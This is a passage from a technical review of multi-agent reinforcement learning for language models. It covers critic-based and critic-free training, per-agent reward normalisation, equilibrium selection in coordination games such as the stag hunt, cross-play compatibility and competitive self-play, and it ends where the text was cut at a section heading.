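MAGRPO, the method Liu and colleagues used to train their summary-writing pairs, has no critic. Unlike GRPO, it does not use clipping or divide by the group's standard deviation. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares MAGRPO with two methods that train critics. CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic, which takes only that agent's conversation as input, while CoLLM-CC uses one central critic that takes both conversations.

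All three methods give the two agents a shared reward, and the agents write at the same time without seeing each other's current text. In the one-turn writing tasks, two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarise Reddit posts or expand the abstracts of scientific papers into introductions. In the two-turn coding task, one model writes a helper function and another writes the main function. In two four-turn Minecraft games, the agents place blocks to spell out a word, or build a house while fighting off spiders. The table gives averages over five runs:

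| Task | Measure | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Normalised return | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Paper introductions | Normalised return | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding | Pass rate | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft word | Overlap with target | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft house | Overlap with target | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

CoLLM-DC did not converge on either Minecraft game. On the coding task it oscillated after about 4,500 steps. It was also unsteady on the paper introductions, although its final score there was within a point of the best. Liu and colleagues attribute this to nonstationarity. Each critic predicts reward from one agent's conversation, but the reward also depends on a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. In the Minecraft games, the prediction errors build up over four turns. In coding, one wrong token can make the whole program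 fail, so rewards drop abruptly.

However, the separate critics also never see the partner's text, which would make their predictions worse even if the partner had stopped learning. A run with a frozen partner would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

MAGRPO's weakness on the longer tasks comes more from noise in its gradient estimates. At every turn it samples K joint answers to each conversation so far, so the number of conversations grows by a factor of K each turn. For two agents and four turns, K = 4 would require 680 model calls per episode, while K = 2 requires 60. Liu and colleagues therefore used K = 2 in Minecraft, which made the estimates noisier. On the coding task, with K = 4, MAGRPO nearly matched the central critic but needed about 5,000 steps to stabilise, compared with 2,000 for the central critic. Training with the central critic still used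 more computing time, at 11.1 GPU-hours against 4.5 for MAGRPO.

The data sets are very small. Each Minecraft game had eight training tasks and two test tasks, and the coding task had 66 examples for training and 16 for testing. The large lead in the word-building game was therefore measured on two test structures.

### Mismatched reward statistics

A team can also become unstable because GRPO applies the same scale to agents that receive different rewards. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem in *Dr. MAS*. Standard GRPO for teams computes a single advantage for each rollout (one complete attempt at the task) from the group's mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, and applies it to everything the agents wrote in that rollout.

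But agents don't all act in the same rollouts, or equally often. A search agent, for instance, may act only when the question looks hard. Let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards attached to agent k's own texts. Feng and colleagues show that the mean squared size of agent k's gradient is

E‖g_k‖² = E‖z_k‖² × (σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²)/σ² + Δ_k

Here g_k is one text's contribution to the gradient, and z_k is the same contribution before multiplication by the advantage. The fraction is the average squared advantage over agent k's texts. The last term, Δ_k, is the covariance between the squared size of z_k and the squared advantage. Feng and colleagues report that Δ_k is usually much smaller than the first term.

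Suppose four out of five rollouts succeed and the search agent acts only in the one that fails. Then μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4, while μ_k and σ_k are both zero. The fraction is 0.64/0.16 = 4, so the search agent's gradient is typically twice as large as it would be with a fraction of 1. Subtracting the wrong mean makes individual updates larger and more erratic, although it doesn't change their average direction if the mean is unrelated to what the agent writes.

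Dr. MAS replaces the group's statistics with the agent's own:

A = (R − μ_k)/σ_k

The fraction then equals 1 for every agent whose rewards vary. (In the example they don't vary, so the search agent gets no update from that group.)

This kind of instability can arise even when every other agent is frozen, because the search agent would still act mainly in harder rollouts, so the group's mean reward would still be the wrong baseline for it. Dr. MAS therefore corrects a problem of multi-agent training, but it doesn't address nonstationarity.

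Feng and colleagues tested it on two kinds of team. For mathematics, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt, with at most two rounds and groups of eight rollouts. For search, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, a search agent writes queries, and an answer agent writes the final reply, with at most four turns and groups of five. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a small penalty for invalid outputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 samples per question and over all test sets:

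| Task and model size | One model trained alone | Team weights | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 55.9 | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| | | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 56.6 | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| | | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | 32.5 | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| | | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | 42.1 | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| | | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

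The paper reports that Dr. MAS improves on plain GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search. These are relative gains, equivalent to about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from the team of three separate 7B models, where training with plain GRPO collapsed. The search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became numerically undefined, and the team learned to stop calling the search agent. In the other three search configurations, Dr. MAS outperformed plain GRPO by about 1.8 percentage points on average.

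An ablation on the configuration that collapsed tested the two changes separately. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 39.1% with each agent's own mean, to 42.9% with its own standard deviation, and to 43.8% with both. Either change alone evidently prevents most of the damage, but the ablation doesn't show how much each would add to a run that was already stable.

The formula probably can't explain the collapse by itself. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit if the fraction does. But in a group of N rollouts, no reward can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the fraction can't exceed N − 1. For the search teams' groups of five, the limit is 4, which at most doubles the typical gradient. For the mathematics teams, where each role acts once or twice per rollout, the limit with pass-or-fail rewards is 5/3, which raises the gradient by at most 29%.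 A doubling might start a runaway increase, but something else must have contributed to a gradient of 80. Reusing data may have contributed, since the search teams trained on each batch for five update iterations.

### What normalisation does to a shared reward

Dividing by a standard deviation also changes what the agents maximise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect for one model with a pass-or-fail reward. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). In the limit of a very large group, the average GRPO update is therefore

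∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ [2·arcsin(√p)]

The mean reward that GRPO subtracts cancels out of this average. GRPO thus maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. This function rises with p, but it is steepest when p is near 0 or 1.

Davis and Recht don't consider teams. The extension that follows is a new step, but a short one. Let pₓ be the probability that the team solves prompt x, which depends on every agent's weights. If the agents share the reward and GRPO computes one standard deviation per prompt for the whole team, then agent i's average update on that prompt is

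∇ᵢ pₓ / √(pₓ(1 − pₓ)) = ∇ᵢ [2·arcsin(√pₓ)]

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own weights. Over all prompts, every agent climbs the same function:

F = Σₓ 2·arcsin(√pₓ)

F is a common potential, so the agents are still in a potential game after normalisation. This argument assumes fresh rollouts, no clipping, and updates that sum over everything an agent wrote in a rollout. Some multi-turn versions of GRPO average over turns instead, which introduces a separate bias. The convergence theorems don't automatically apply, because they require a gradient that changes at a limited rate, and the slope of F grows without bound as a pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

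With several prompts, F can have peaks that the average pass rate lacks. Suppose the planner must use one style for two problems it can't tell apart. The first style gives a pass rate of 75% on both problems, and the second gives 99% on one and 40% on the other. The first has the higher average, 75% against 69.5%, so gradient ascent on the average always leads to it. But F is 4.19 for the first style and 4.31 for the second, and both are local peaks. Gradient ascent on F will move the planner towards the second style if it starts with more than about 49% probability on that style.

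Small groups largely remove this distortion. Davis and Recht also derived the exact function for a group of any size, and the same argument extends it to teams. With a very large group, the factor that multiplies ∇p is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. With groups of eight, it stays between 1.86 and 2.65, and the first style is the only resting point in the example. This happens because groups with identical rewards contribute no gradient, as both *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) point out. At a pass rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both a pass and a failure.

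The common potential can disappear if each agent has its own divisor and that divisor varies from prompt to prompt. The variation changes how much each prompt counts, so two agents may optimise different functions. A divisor that is the same for every prompt changes only the agent's step size.

In an extreme case, agents with a shared reward end up in conflict. Suppose the planner and solver each choose a format and can't tell two prompts apart. The team succeeds on prompt A if the formats match and on prompt B if they differ. If the formats match with probability m, the pass rates are m and 1 − m, which average ½ whatever the agents do. Now suppose the planner's divisors give prompt A three times the weight of prompt B, and the solver's divisors do the reverse. The planner follows the gradient of 3m + (1 − m) = 1 + 2m, which favours matching, while the solver follows the gradient of m +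 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, which favours mismatching. This is matching pennies, a game in which simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards.

Dr. MAS divides by a separate standard deviation for each agent, though these differ only when the agents act in different rollouts or different numbers of times. Its smoother training curves show no sign of such a conflict. MAGRPO avoids the issue because it doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so its agents are trained to increase the expected reward itself.

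### Tasks on which joint training was stable

All three methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison learned the Reddit summarisation task without trouble. The task has only one turn, and its reward gives partial credit, so nearly every answer provides some information to learn from. In the earlier MAGRPO experiments, ten runs on the same task improved steadily except for a temporary fall in the style score during the first 100 steps.

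Training with MAGRPO was also stable on coding problems that divide naturally into a helper function and a main function. The two trained models together passed 71.2% of tests in one turn and 75.0% with a second turn of feedback, compared with 66.7% for a fine-tuned single model of about their combined size. On the standard HumanEval problems, many of which are too simple to divide, the runs varied more and the pair's test scores were close to the single model's. Both cases trained two models, so the difference came from the choice of problems.

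A second learner can even make training steadier. In *Co-RL* (2026), several agents train without known answers by using one another's answers as provisional labels. Accuracy rose steadily with all four base models tested, and the agents did not collapse into identical answers. Under the same conditions, several methods in which a model rewards itself became unstable, and one of them, TTRL, eventually lost accuracy.

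*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trained three interacting roles and reported improvement for more than 250 steps, which it attributes to the roles' interaction and the quality of the questions they generate. R-Zero, an earlier system with two roles, reported improvement over only 45 steps for its solver and 15 for its question-writer.

### How practice departs from the theorems

Even stable runs don't meet the conditions of the potential-game theorems, partly because they use adapters. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) model adapters as a restricted set of parameters. They prove that the hardest subtask determines how much data a team needs when subtasks are independent, and that the difficulties add up when subtasks depend on each other. Their analysis assumes that training finds the best available policies for the data, so it doesn't establish whether learning converges.

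| What the theorems assume | What the training runs do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, or unbiased estimates of them | Feng and colleagues use groups of five or eight rollouts. Liu and colleagues' critics are still learning when the agents rely on them. | Small groups add noise, and an inaccurate critic can push updates in the wrong direction. |
| Small, unclipped steps on current data | GRPO clips its updates, often over several passes through a batch. MAGRPO does neither. | Clipping weakens some updates, so the total need not follow the gradient of the potential. Reused data describe earlier partners. |
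| A separate adjustable probability for every action in every state | Runs train network weights or, as in Su and Wu's model, a restricted set such as an adapter. | Training can stop where no small change to the weights helps, although a better policy exists. |
| Every agent sees the full state | Liu and colleagues' agents see only their own conversations. Xie and colleagues' agents share one transcript. | An agent that can't see its partner's text may be unable to play the best response to it. |
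| Each agent has its own policy | Feng and colleagues test both separate and shared weights. | With shared weights, no agent can change its policy alone, so a resting point need not be a Nash equilibrium. |
| All agents climb one potential | Wu and colleagues add a separate divergence penalty for each role. Dr. MAS uses a separate divisor for each agent. | The agents' objectives can differ even though they share the task reward. |

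## When there are several equilibria, which one is reached?

If a game has several equilibria, the one that independent learners reach depends largely on where they start. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which training leads to it, and the best equilibrium's basin can be small. Learners tend to avoid actions that do badly when a partner makes a mistake, even if those actions give the highest reward when both cooperate. For language models, pretraining and prompts determine the starting point, but few experiments have tracked joint fine-tuning from different starting points.

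### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses hare always earns 3, and one who hunts stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second hunters choose stag. The first hunter earns 4q on average from stag and 3 from hare, so the slope of its reward in p is 4q − 3. With small steps of size η, the updates are

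p ← p + η(4q − 3)  and  q ← q + η(4p − 3)

As in the format-matching game, the difference p − q shrinks, while p + q − 1.5 is multiplied by 1 + 4η at each step until a probability reaches 0 or 1. The hunters therefore reach stag only if p + q starts above 1.5. In the square of possible starting points, these form a corner triangle with two sides of length one half and an area of one eighth. The rest lead to hare, except for points exactly on the dividing line, which lead to a mixed equilibrium at p = q = 0.75. With η = 0.05, hunters that both start at 80% stag reach 100% in nine steps, while hunters that both start at 70% reach 0% in fifteen.

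Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both hunters earn more there. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that it earns more against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 2. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies language models in stag hunts with corrupted messages, traces the distinction to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 work.

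The stag hunt is also a potential game. Its potential Φ is 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag, and 0 otherwise. Both learners climb Φ, which is highest at the equilibrium that gives each of them the lower payoff.

The size of a basin depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. Under natural policy gradient with very small steps, about 16% of starting points in this game lead to stag. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested a grid of 441 starting points in their own stag hunt. Ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0% of them, and an update that also anticipates the partner's learning reached it from 42.6%. The term added to anticipate the partner shifts the point where learning settles away from the original equilibrium, so the researchers recommend fading it out once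 the agents are inside the right basin.

Learners' attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium they reach. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), hare yields only 2, so stag and hare have the same expected payoff against a partner equally likely to choose either. Strongly risk-averse learners still settled on hare, with team returns near 20. Less risk-averse learners settled on stag, with returns of about 60, but their returns fell sharply when a partner began making errors.

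### When a partner's mistakes are costly

Sharing the reward helps in the stag hunt. If each hunter received the average of the two payoffs, 72% of starting points would lead to stag. But learners with identical rewards can still miss the best joint action, as Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed in 1998 with the climbing game. Both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
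|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. The first agent's three actions then earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 on average, and the second agent's earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore move towards action 3, where they earn 5. From there the first agent can get 6 by switching to action 2, after which the second can get 7 by doing the same. They stop at 7 because they can reach 11 only by switching to action 1 together, and if only one switches, both get −30.

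Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. A learner rates an action by its average result against the partner's current behaviour, and action 1 scores very badly by that measure. If the partner is choosing between actions 1 and 2, action 1 is the best reply only when the partner picks it more than 73% of the time. This is consistent with the potential-game theorems, because the outcome worth 7 is a Nash equilibrium.

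### Selection under persistent noise

In the examples so far, the learners' initial policies determine which equilibrium they reach. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied in 1993 what happens when players keep making small mistakes. In their model, a finite population repeatedly plays a two-action game. Actions that do better spread, and each player occasionally changes action at random. As the mistake rate approaches zero, a large enough population spends almost all of its time, in the long run, at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

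This happens because leaving the hare equilibrium takes more mistakes than leaving the stag equilibrium. In a population of 100 hunters, stag is the better choice only if more than 75% of the others hunt it. About 25 simultaneous mistakes can move the population from stag to hare, but moving it back takes about 75. As mistakes become rarer, switches from hare to stag become rare much faster than switches from stag to hare.

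H. Peyton Young obtained a similar result in the same year for players who respond to a random sample of past play. If a hunter looks at eight past choices, two mistaken choices of hare make hare as good as stag, but it takes six mistaken choices of stag to make stag as good as hare. Young called an equilibrium "stochastically stable" if play still spends a positive share of the time there as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. In two-action coordination games, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium if the samples are large enough but cover only part of the remembered history, though in games with more actions it may not be.

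Both results assume that mistakes are independent and about equally likely in every situation. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the mistake rate can vary with the situation, suitable rates can select any strict equilibrium. The predicted equilibrium can also take an extremely long time to reach. If each of 100 stag hunters errs 1% of the time, 26 of them will err together roughly once in 10²⁸ rounds.

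These models describe fine-tuning poorly. Fine-tuning ends after hundreds or thousands of updates, policies usually become less random during training, and a language model's errors depend heavily on context. *Be Careful Who You Trust* cautions that these theories don't establish that language models follow the same dynamics. The starting point probably affects which equilibrium a training run reaches much more than stochastic stability does.

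### What sets the starting point for language models?

The share of starting points that lead to an equilibrium equals the probability of reaching it only if every starting point is equally likely, and a pretrained model doesn't start at random. In the planner and solver example, let p be the probability that the planner writes a real plan and f the probability that the solver follows it. Using the accuracies from earlier, the slopes are 0.3f for the planner and 0.3p − 0.1 for the solver, so p + f − ⅓ grows in the same way as the hunters' sum. The pair reaches the intended equilibrium if p + f starts above one third, as it does for 94% of possible starting points. But if the base model writes real plans 10% of the time and follows them 10% of the time, training stops with the planner writing real plans 12% of the time and the solver ignoring all of them.

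Shared weights restrict the starting point further. If one policy plays both hunters with the same prompt, then p = q, and it learns to hunt stag from any start above 75%, which is a quarter of the possible starting values, compared with an eighth when p and q can differ. Two separate copies of one model with the same prompt also start with p = q. Two different base models might start at 95% and 50% stag, and both would end up hunting hare.

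These are calculations. Most of the evidence about real models comes from ones that hadn't been trained on the game in question. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, leave it off, give up 5 of the reward to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, for a shared reward of 10 or −10, or takes a safe 0.5. The players would earn 10 if they both took the light to mean "cat", or both took it to mean "dog". If they haven't agreed on a convention, the most they can be sure of is the 5 from removing the wall.

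Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the convention that the light being on means "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading natural. Several models, playing Alice, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, mostly removed the wall.

Changing the wording without changing the payoffs also affected the models' choices. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light" made the GPT models remove the wall more often and made Qwen3-14B end the game more often, especially when the description was in German. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy cut its rate of removing the wall from about 75% to 5%. Hayler and colleagues found that this instruction made coordination worse, even though copies of one model could in principle use a shared sense of what is natural to coordinate.

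*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. Its test games include two stag hunts. Hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so more than two thirds of the time in the standard game, or more than three quarters of the time in the riskier one. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) tries to steer a model towards the hare equilibrium by adding the line "You are risk averse" to its prompt.

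Whether such differences survive joint fine-tuning is mostly conjecture. A good test would train pairs from several base models and many random seeds on a game with known equilibria, then count how often they reach each one. Huh and Mohapatra (2025) ran something fairly close to this test in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, with weights shared between the players, in 16 separate runs on games that included the stag hunt. The untrained model rarely played an equilibrium. After training, the players tended to settle consistently on one equilibrium in games that had several requiring coordination. However, part of the training rewarded the model for naming the action that a chosen solution concept prescribed, and another part rewarded joint strategies that fitted that concept. The runs are therefore weak evidence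 of which equilibrium the models would have found by pursuing their payoffs.

### Does unstable selection explain poor teamwork?

Teams of language models often fail to beat one strong model that samples several answers and keeps the best. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a core cause is unstable equilibrium selection. One agent may divide the task into parts while another expects a debate, although either convention would work if both agents followed it. Their earlier system, described in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, was designed to reach an equilibrium but had no rule for choosing among several.

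They prove that if two equilibria differ in total reward, and learning keeps reaching the worse one with at least some fixed probability, the accumulated loss grows in proportion to the length of training. The result is correct, but it assumes the instability it is supposed to explain and gives no reason to think that real teams keep switching between equilibria.

DICE addresses this by adding an entropy bonus, with a temperature that can vary between agents and situations. The target is a form of quantal response equilibrium, as in the regularised zero-sum games. Xie and colleagues state that there is only one such equilibrium if the lowest temperature exceeds L_c, a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's policies. In their example game, matching on L gives a reward of 1, matching on R gives 0.7 and a mismatch gives nothing. The game has three regularised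 equilibria below a temperature of about 0.26 and only one above it, in which the agents favour L, though expected reward falls as the temperature rises.

In that game L is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so it can't show which of the two properties the bonus favours. The stag hunt can. Its regularised equilibria at temperature α satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp((3 − 4p)/α))

with q = p. Above a temperature of about 0.28 only one solution remains, and it favours hare. Just above that point the hunters almost never choose stag, and at a temperature of 1 they choose it 6% of the time. The entropy bonus obtains uniqueness by changing the game, and here it removes the equilibrium that a designer would want.

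DICE-FT, the fine-tuning variant, uses a coordinator that sends a message of at most 70 tokens to three agents, which then answer separately. It trains the agents' adapters with a clipped policy gradient and an entropy bonus weighted at 0.01 or 0.1, depending on how uncertain a frozen reference model is about the next token. It also rejects updates that drift too far from the reference.

On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, a DICE-FT team of three 4-billion-parameter models averaged 79.8%. That is 8.5 points above the best other fine-tuned team of the same size. The rival team set a low bar, though. It averaged 71.3%, while a single instruction-tuned model of that size, with a few worked examples in its prompt, reached 76.4% with no further training. (Both teams started from base models without instruction tuning.)

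The 8.5 points also can't all count as evidence about equilibrium selection, because DICE-FT adds critics, a coordinator and limits on updates as well as the bonus. DICE-PC, which leaves the language models frozen and learns settings such as their sampling temperature, provides a cleaner comparison. With one attempt per problem, it beat the same team with fixed settings by 1.3 points. In a text version of the card game Hanabi, removing the entropy bonus cut DICE-PC's score from 18.7 to 14.3. Quadrupling the temperatures cut it to 15.4, even though the estimated margin for uniqueness grew. Some entropy clearly helped, but it may have done so by improving exploration rather than equilibrium selection.

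Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness condition can be conservative at the scale of language models. They checked it directly only in text Hanabi, where they trained a small decision layer on top of two frozen models. They report that the lowest temperature there exceeded L_c by 0.074, which is hard to reconcile with their listed settings, where the lowest temperature is 0.01. For the larger benchmarks they monitored how far the policies drifted, which they say cannot certify uniqueness. Their account of failures on planning tasks also fits the theory poorly, because the agents typically settled on a consistent but inferior convention.

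### Agents trained apart and then paired

Two pairs of agents can each reach a good equilibrium and still fail when they swap partners. If one planner and solver learned to use numbered steps and another pair learned to use code, each pair always succeeds, but the first planner never matches the second solver. Researchers call performance with the training partner self-play and performance with a separately trained partner cross-play. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions from a table of such pairings, because policies with compatible conventions earn high returns together.

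Arbitrary choices between equivalent options are a common cause of this failure. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two agents earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses each, and 1 if either chooses a third. The best self-play outcome is 2, but nothing in the rules favours the first action over the second, so cross-play across many separately trained pairs would average 0. Agents that always chose the third action would earn 1 with any partner trained the same way.

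Forkel and colleagues prove that, in any finite cooperative game with tabular policies, an entropy bonus above some threshold makes the policy gradient lead to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. Entropy has a single peak, at uniformly random play, and a large enough bonus outweighs the separate peaks in the reward. In the three-action game, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. The resulting policy may be close to random, but each agent's most probable action is also the best reply to its partner's current policy. After training, each agent can therefore always play its most probable action.

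An erratum limits the theorem to exact gradients followed in continuous time. An earlier version also claimed that training with finite steps and noisy gradients would almost surely converge to this policy, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They haven't repaired it, though they still conjecture that the claim is true. For now, the evidence that ordinary training converges to this policy comes from experiments.

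The theorem covers updates that raise the entropy of each decision separately, as PPO's entropy bonus does, but it fails if agents also learn to seek situations where their later choices will be more random. Suppose that earning 2 in the three-action game opens an extra round with ten pointless options. A larger weight on total entropy then strengthens the incentive to coordinate on one of the first two actions. The objective in DICE's uniqueness theorem also counts future entropy, though only each agent's own. If the extra round has 100 pointless options, the game has two incompatible equilibria under that objective at any temperature, so DICE's guarantee is doubtful for games with several steps.

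Training with an entropy bonus also can't always find the best symmetric policy. In one version of Cat & Dog, Alice revealing the animal loses 8 points, so the pair earns 2 points if she reveals it and Bob guesses correctly, compared with 1 point if she ends the game. If Bob's errors are wrong guesses, revealing is better than ending the game only when he guesses correctly more than 95% of the time. A bonus large enough to remove the arbitrary signalling convention keeps Bob too random for that, so Alice ends the game, which is another case of relative overgeneralisation.

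In Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own, raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed self-play scores and almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only with so much entropy that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, found another way to make separate runs compatible. They gave frozen language models the rules of a game and asked them to write a policy as code that would work with unseen partners. The models could test their code only against itself. Policies from independent runs still worked well together, including in Yokai and in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game:

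| Game | Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, 2 players | PPO, entropy weight 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Hanabi, 2 players | PPO, entropy weight 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Hanabi, 3 players | PPO, entropy weight 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Hanabi, 3 players | PPO, entropy weight 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | Forkel and colleagues |
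| Yokai, 9 cards | PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | Chirra and colleagues |
| Yokai, 9 cards | Code by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 | Chirra and colleagues |
| Overcooked V2, one layout | Self-play training | 145 | −81 | Chirra and colleagues |
| Overcooked V2, same layout | Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | Chirra and colleagues |

Models from different families were also compatible. The models tested were newer than most of those in Hayler and colleagues' study and could revise their code after testing it, so the two sets of results don't conflict. These results suggest that a capable pretrained model can avoid arbitrary conventions when instructed to, but they don't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

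For fine-tuned models, the direct evidence is limited to small games. Huh and Mohapatra paired players from different training runs and found that they still reached the target outcomes, but the players had two rounds of conversation first, and all the runs started from the same model with the same objectives. A penalty that pulls every run towards one reference policy might have a similar effect to entropy, since a strong enough pull would make all the runs behave similarly. Their behaviour would reflect the reference model's habits, so teams that started from different base models could still end up with incompatible habits.

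## What happens when language models are trained against each other in competitive games?

Language models that train against each other usually become better players, and some also improve at mathematics or become harder to misuse. These gains don't show that the models approached an equilibrium. Most studies measured win rates, returns against fixed opponents or scores on other tasks, all of which can improve while policies cycle. One 2026 study trained a model for low exploitability, but that single model proposed both players' strategies, so the study didn't test separate learners against each other.

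### One model on both sides

In self-play, a model competes against itself, often with the same weights in both roles and a different prompt for each. The update after each game has two parts, one for each player, and each part adjusts that player's texts according to that player's reward. Two independent opponents would calculate the same two parts, but each would apply only its own to its own weights.

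When both players share weights, one network receives two opposed updates. In matching pennies, these updates cancel exactly if the policy plays both sides with no cue about its role. A policy that shows heads 90% of the time would then never change, although its exploitability is 1.6 out of a possible 2. With a role prompt, the network can act differently on each side, and the outward spiral can return.

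Players that share weights can still cycle through strategies in symmetric games. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that favours rock learns to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again. The main benefits of sharing weights are that one model needs less memory than two and always has an opponent of its own strength.

### Why each role needs its own baseline

In a zero-sum game, the average reward across both roles is always zero, even if one role is much easier to win. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, and the first mover wins 95% of games and loses the rest. Its mean reward is 0.9, and the second mover's is −0.9. If both roles share a baseline of zero, almost everything the model writes as first mover gets a positive advantage, and almost everything it writes as second mover gets a negative one, regardless of quality.

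The remedy, as in Dr. MAS, is to subtract each role's own mean. In this example, that cuts the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.19. The benefit shrinks as the roles become more even. If the first mover wins 70% of games, the average squared advantage falls only to 0.84.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, keep a running average b for each game and role. After a game with reward R, the baseline and advantage are

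b ← 0.95b + 0.05R  and  A = R − b

Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing during training, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%, and its gradients dropped to nearly zero after about 200 steps.

Small gradients of this kind do not indicate equilibrium. Suppose the model plays Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip, receives one card from a three-card deck (jack, queen and king) and can bet one more chip. If the model always writes the same short answer and bets every time, an opponent that folds the jack and calls with the queen or king would win a third of a chip per hand on average.

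### SPIRAL

The SPIRAL models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, and received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. Training lasted 400 steps, without the damping effect of a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Liu, Yu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

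| Starting model | Average score before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 11 points, while the two models with more prior training gained 2 points or less. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 4B base model averaged an 18.7% win rate across six games, and self-play raised this to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model won 57.6% with no game training. The base model also did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker.

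Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits of reasoning, such as working through a problem case by case, which appeared in about 70% of both late game transcripts and mathematics solutions. They also found that self-play worked better than training against fixed opponents. Training against a random player made performance collapse, and training against a fixed language model helped at first and then levelled off. They measured win rates and transfer to other tasks, but not exploitability.

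### Why win rates can rise while policies cycle

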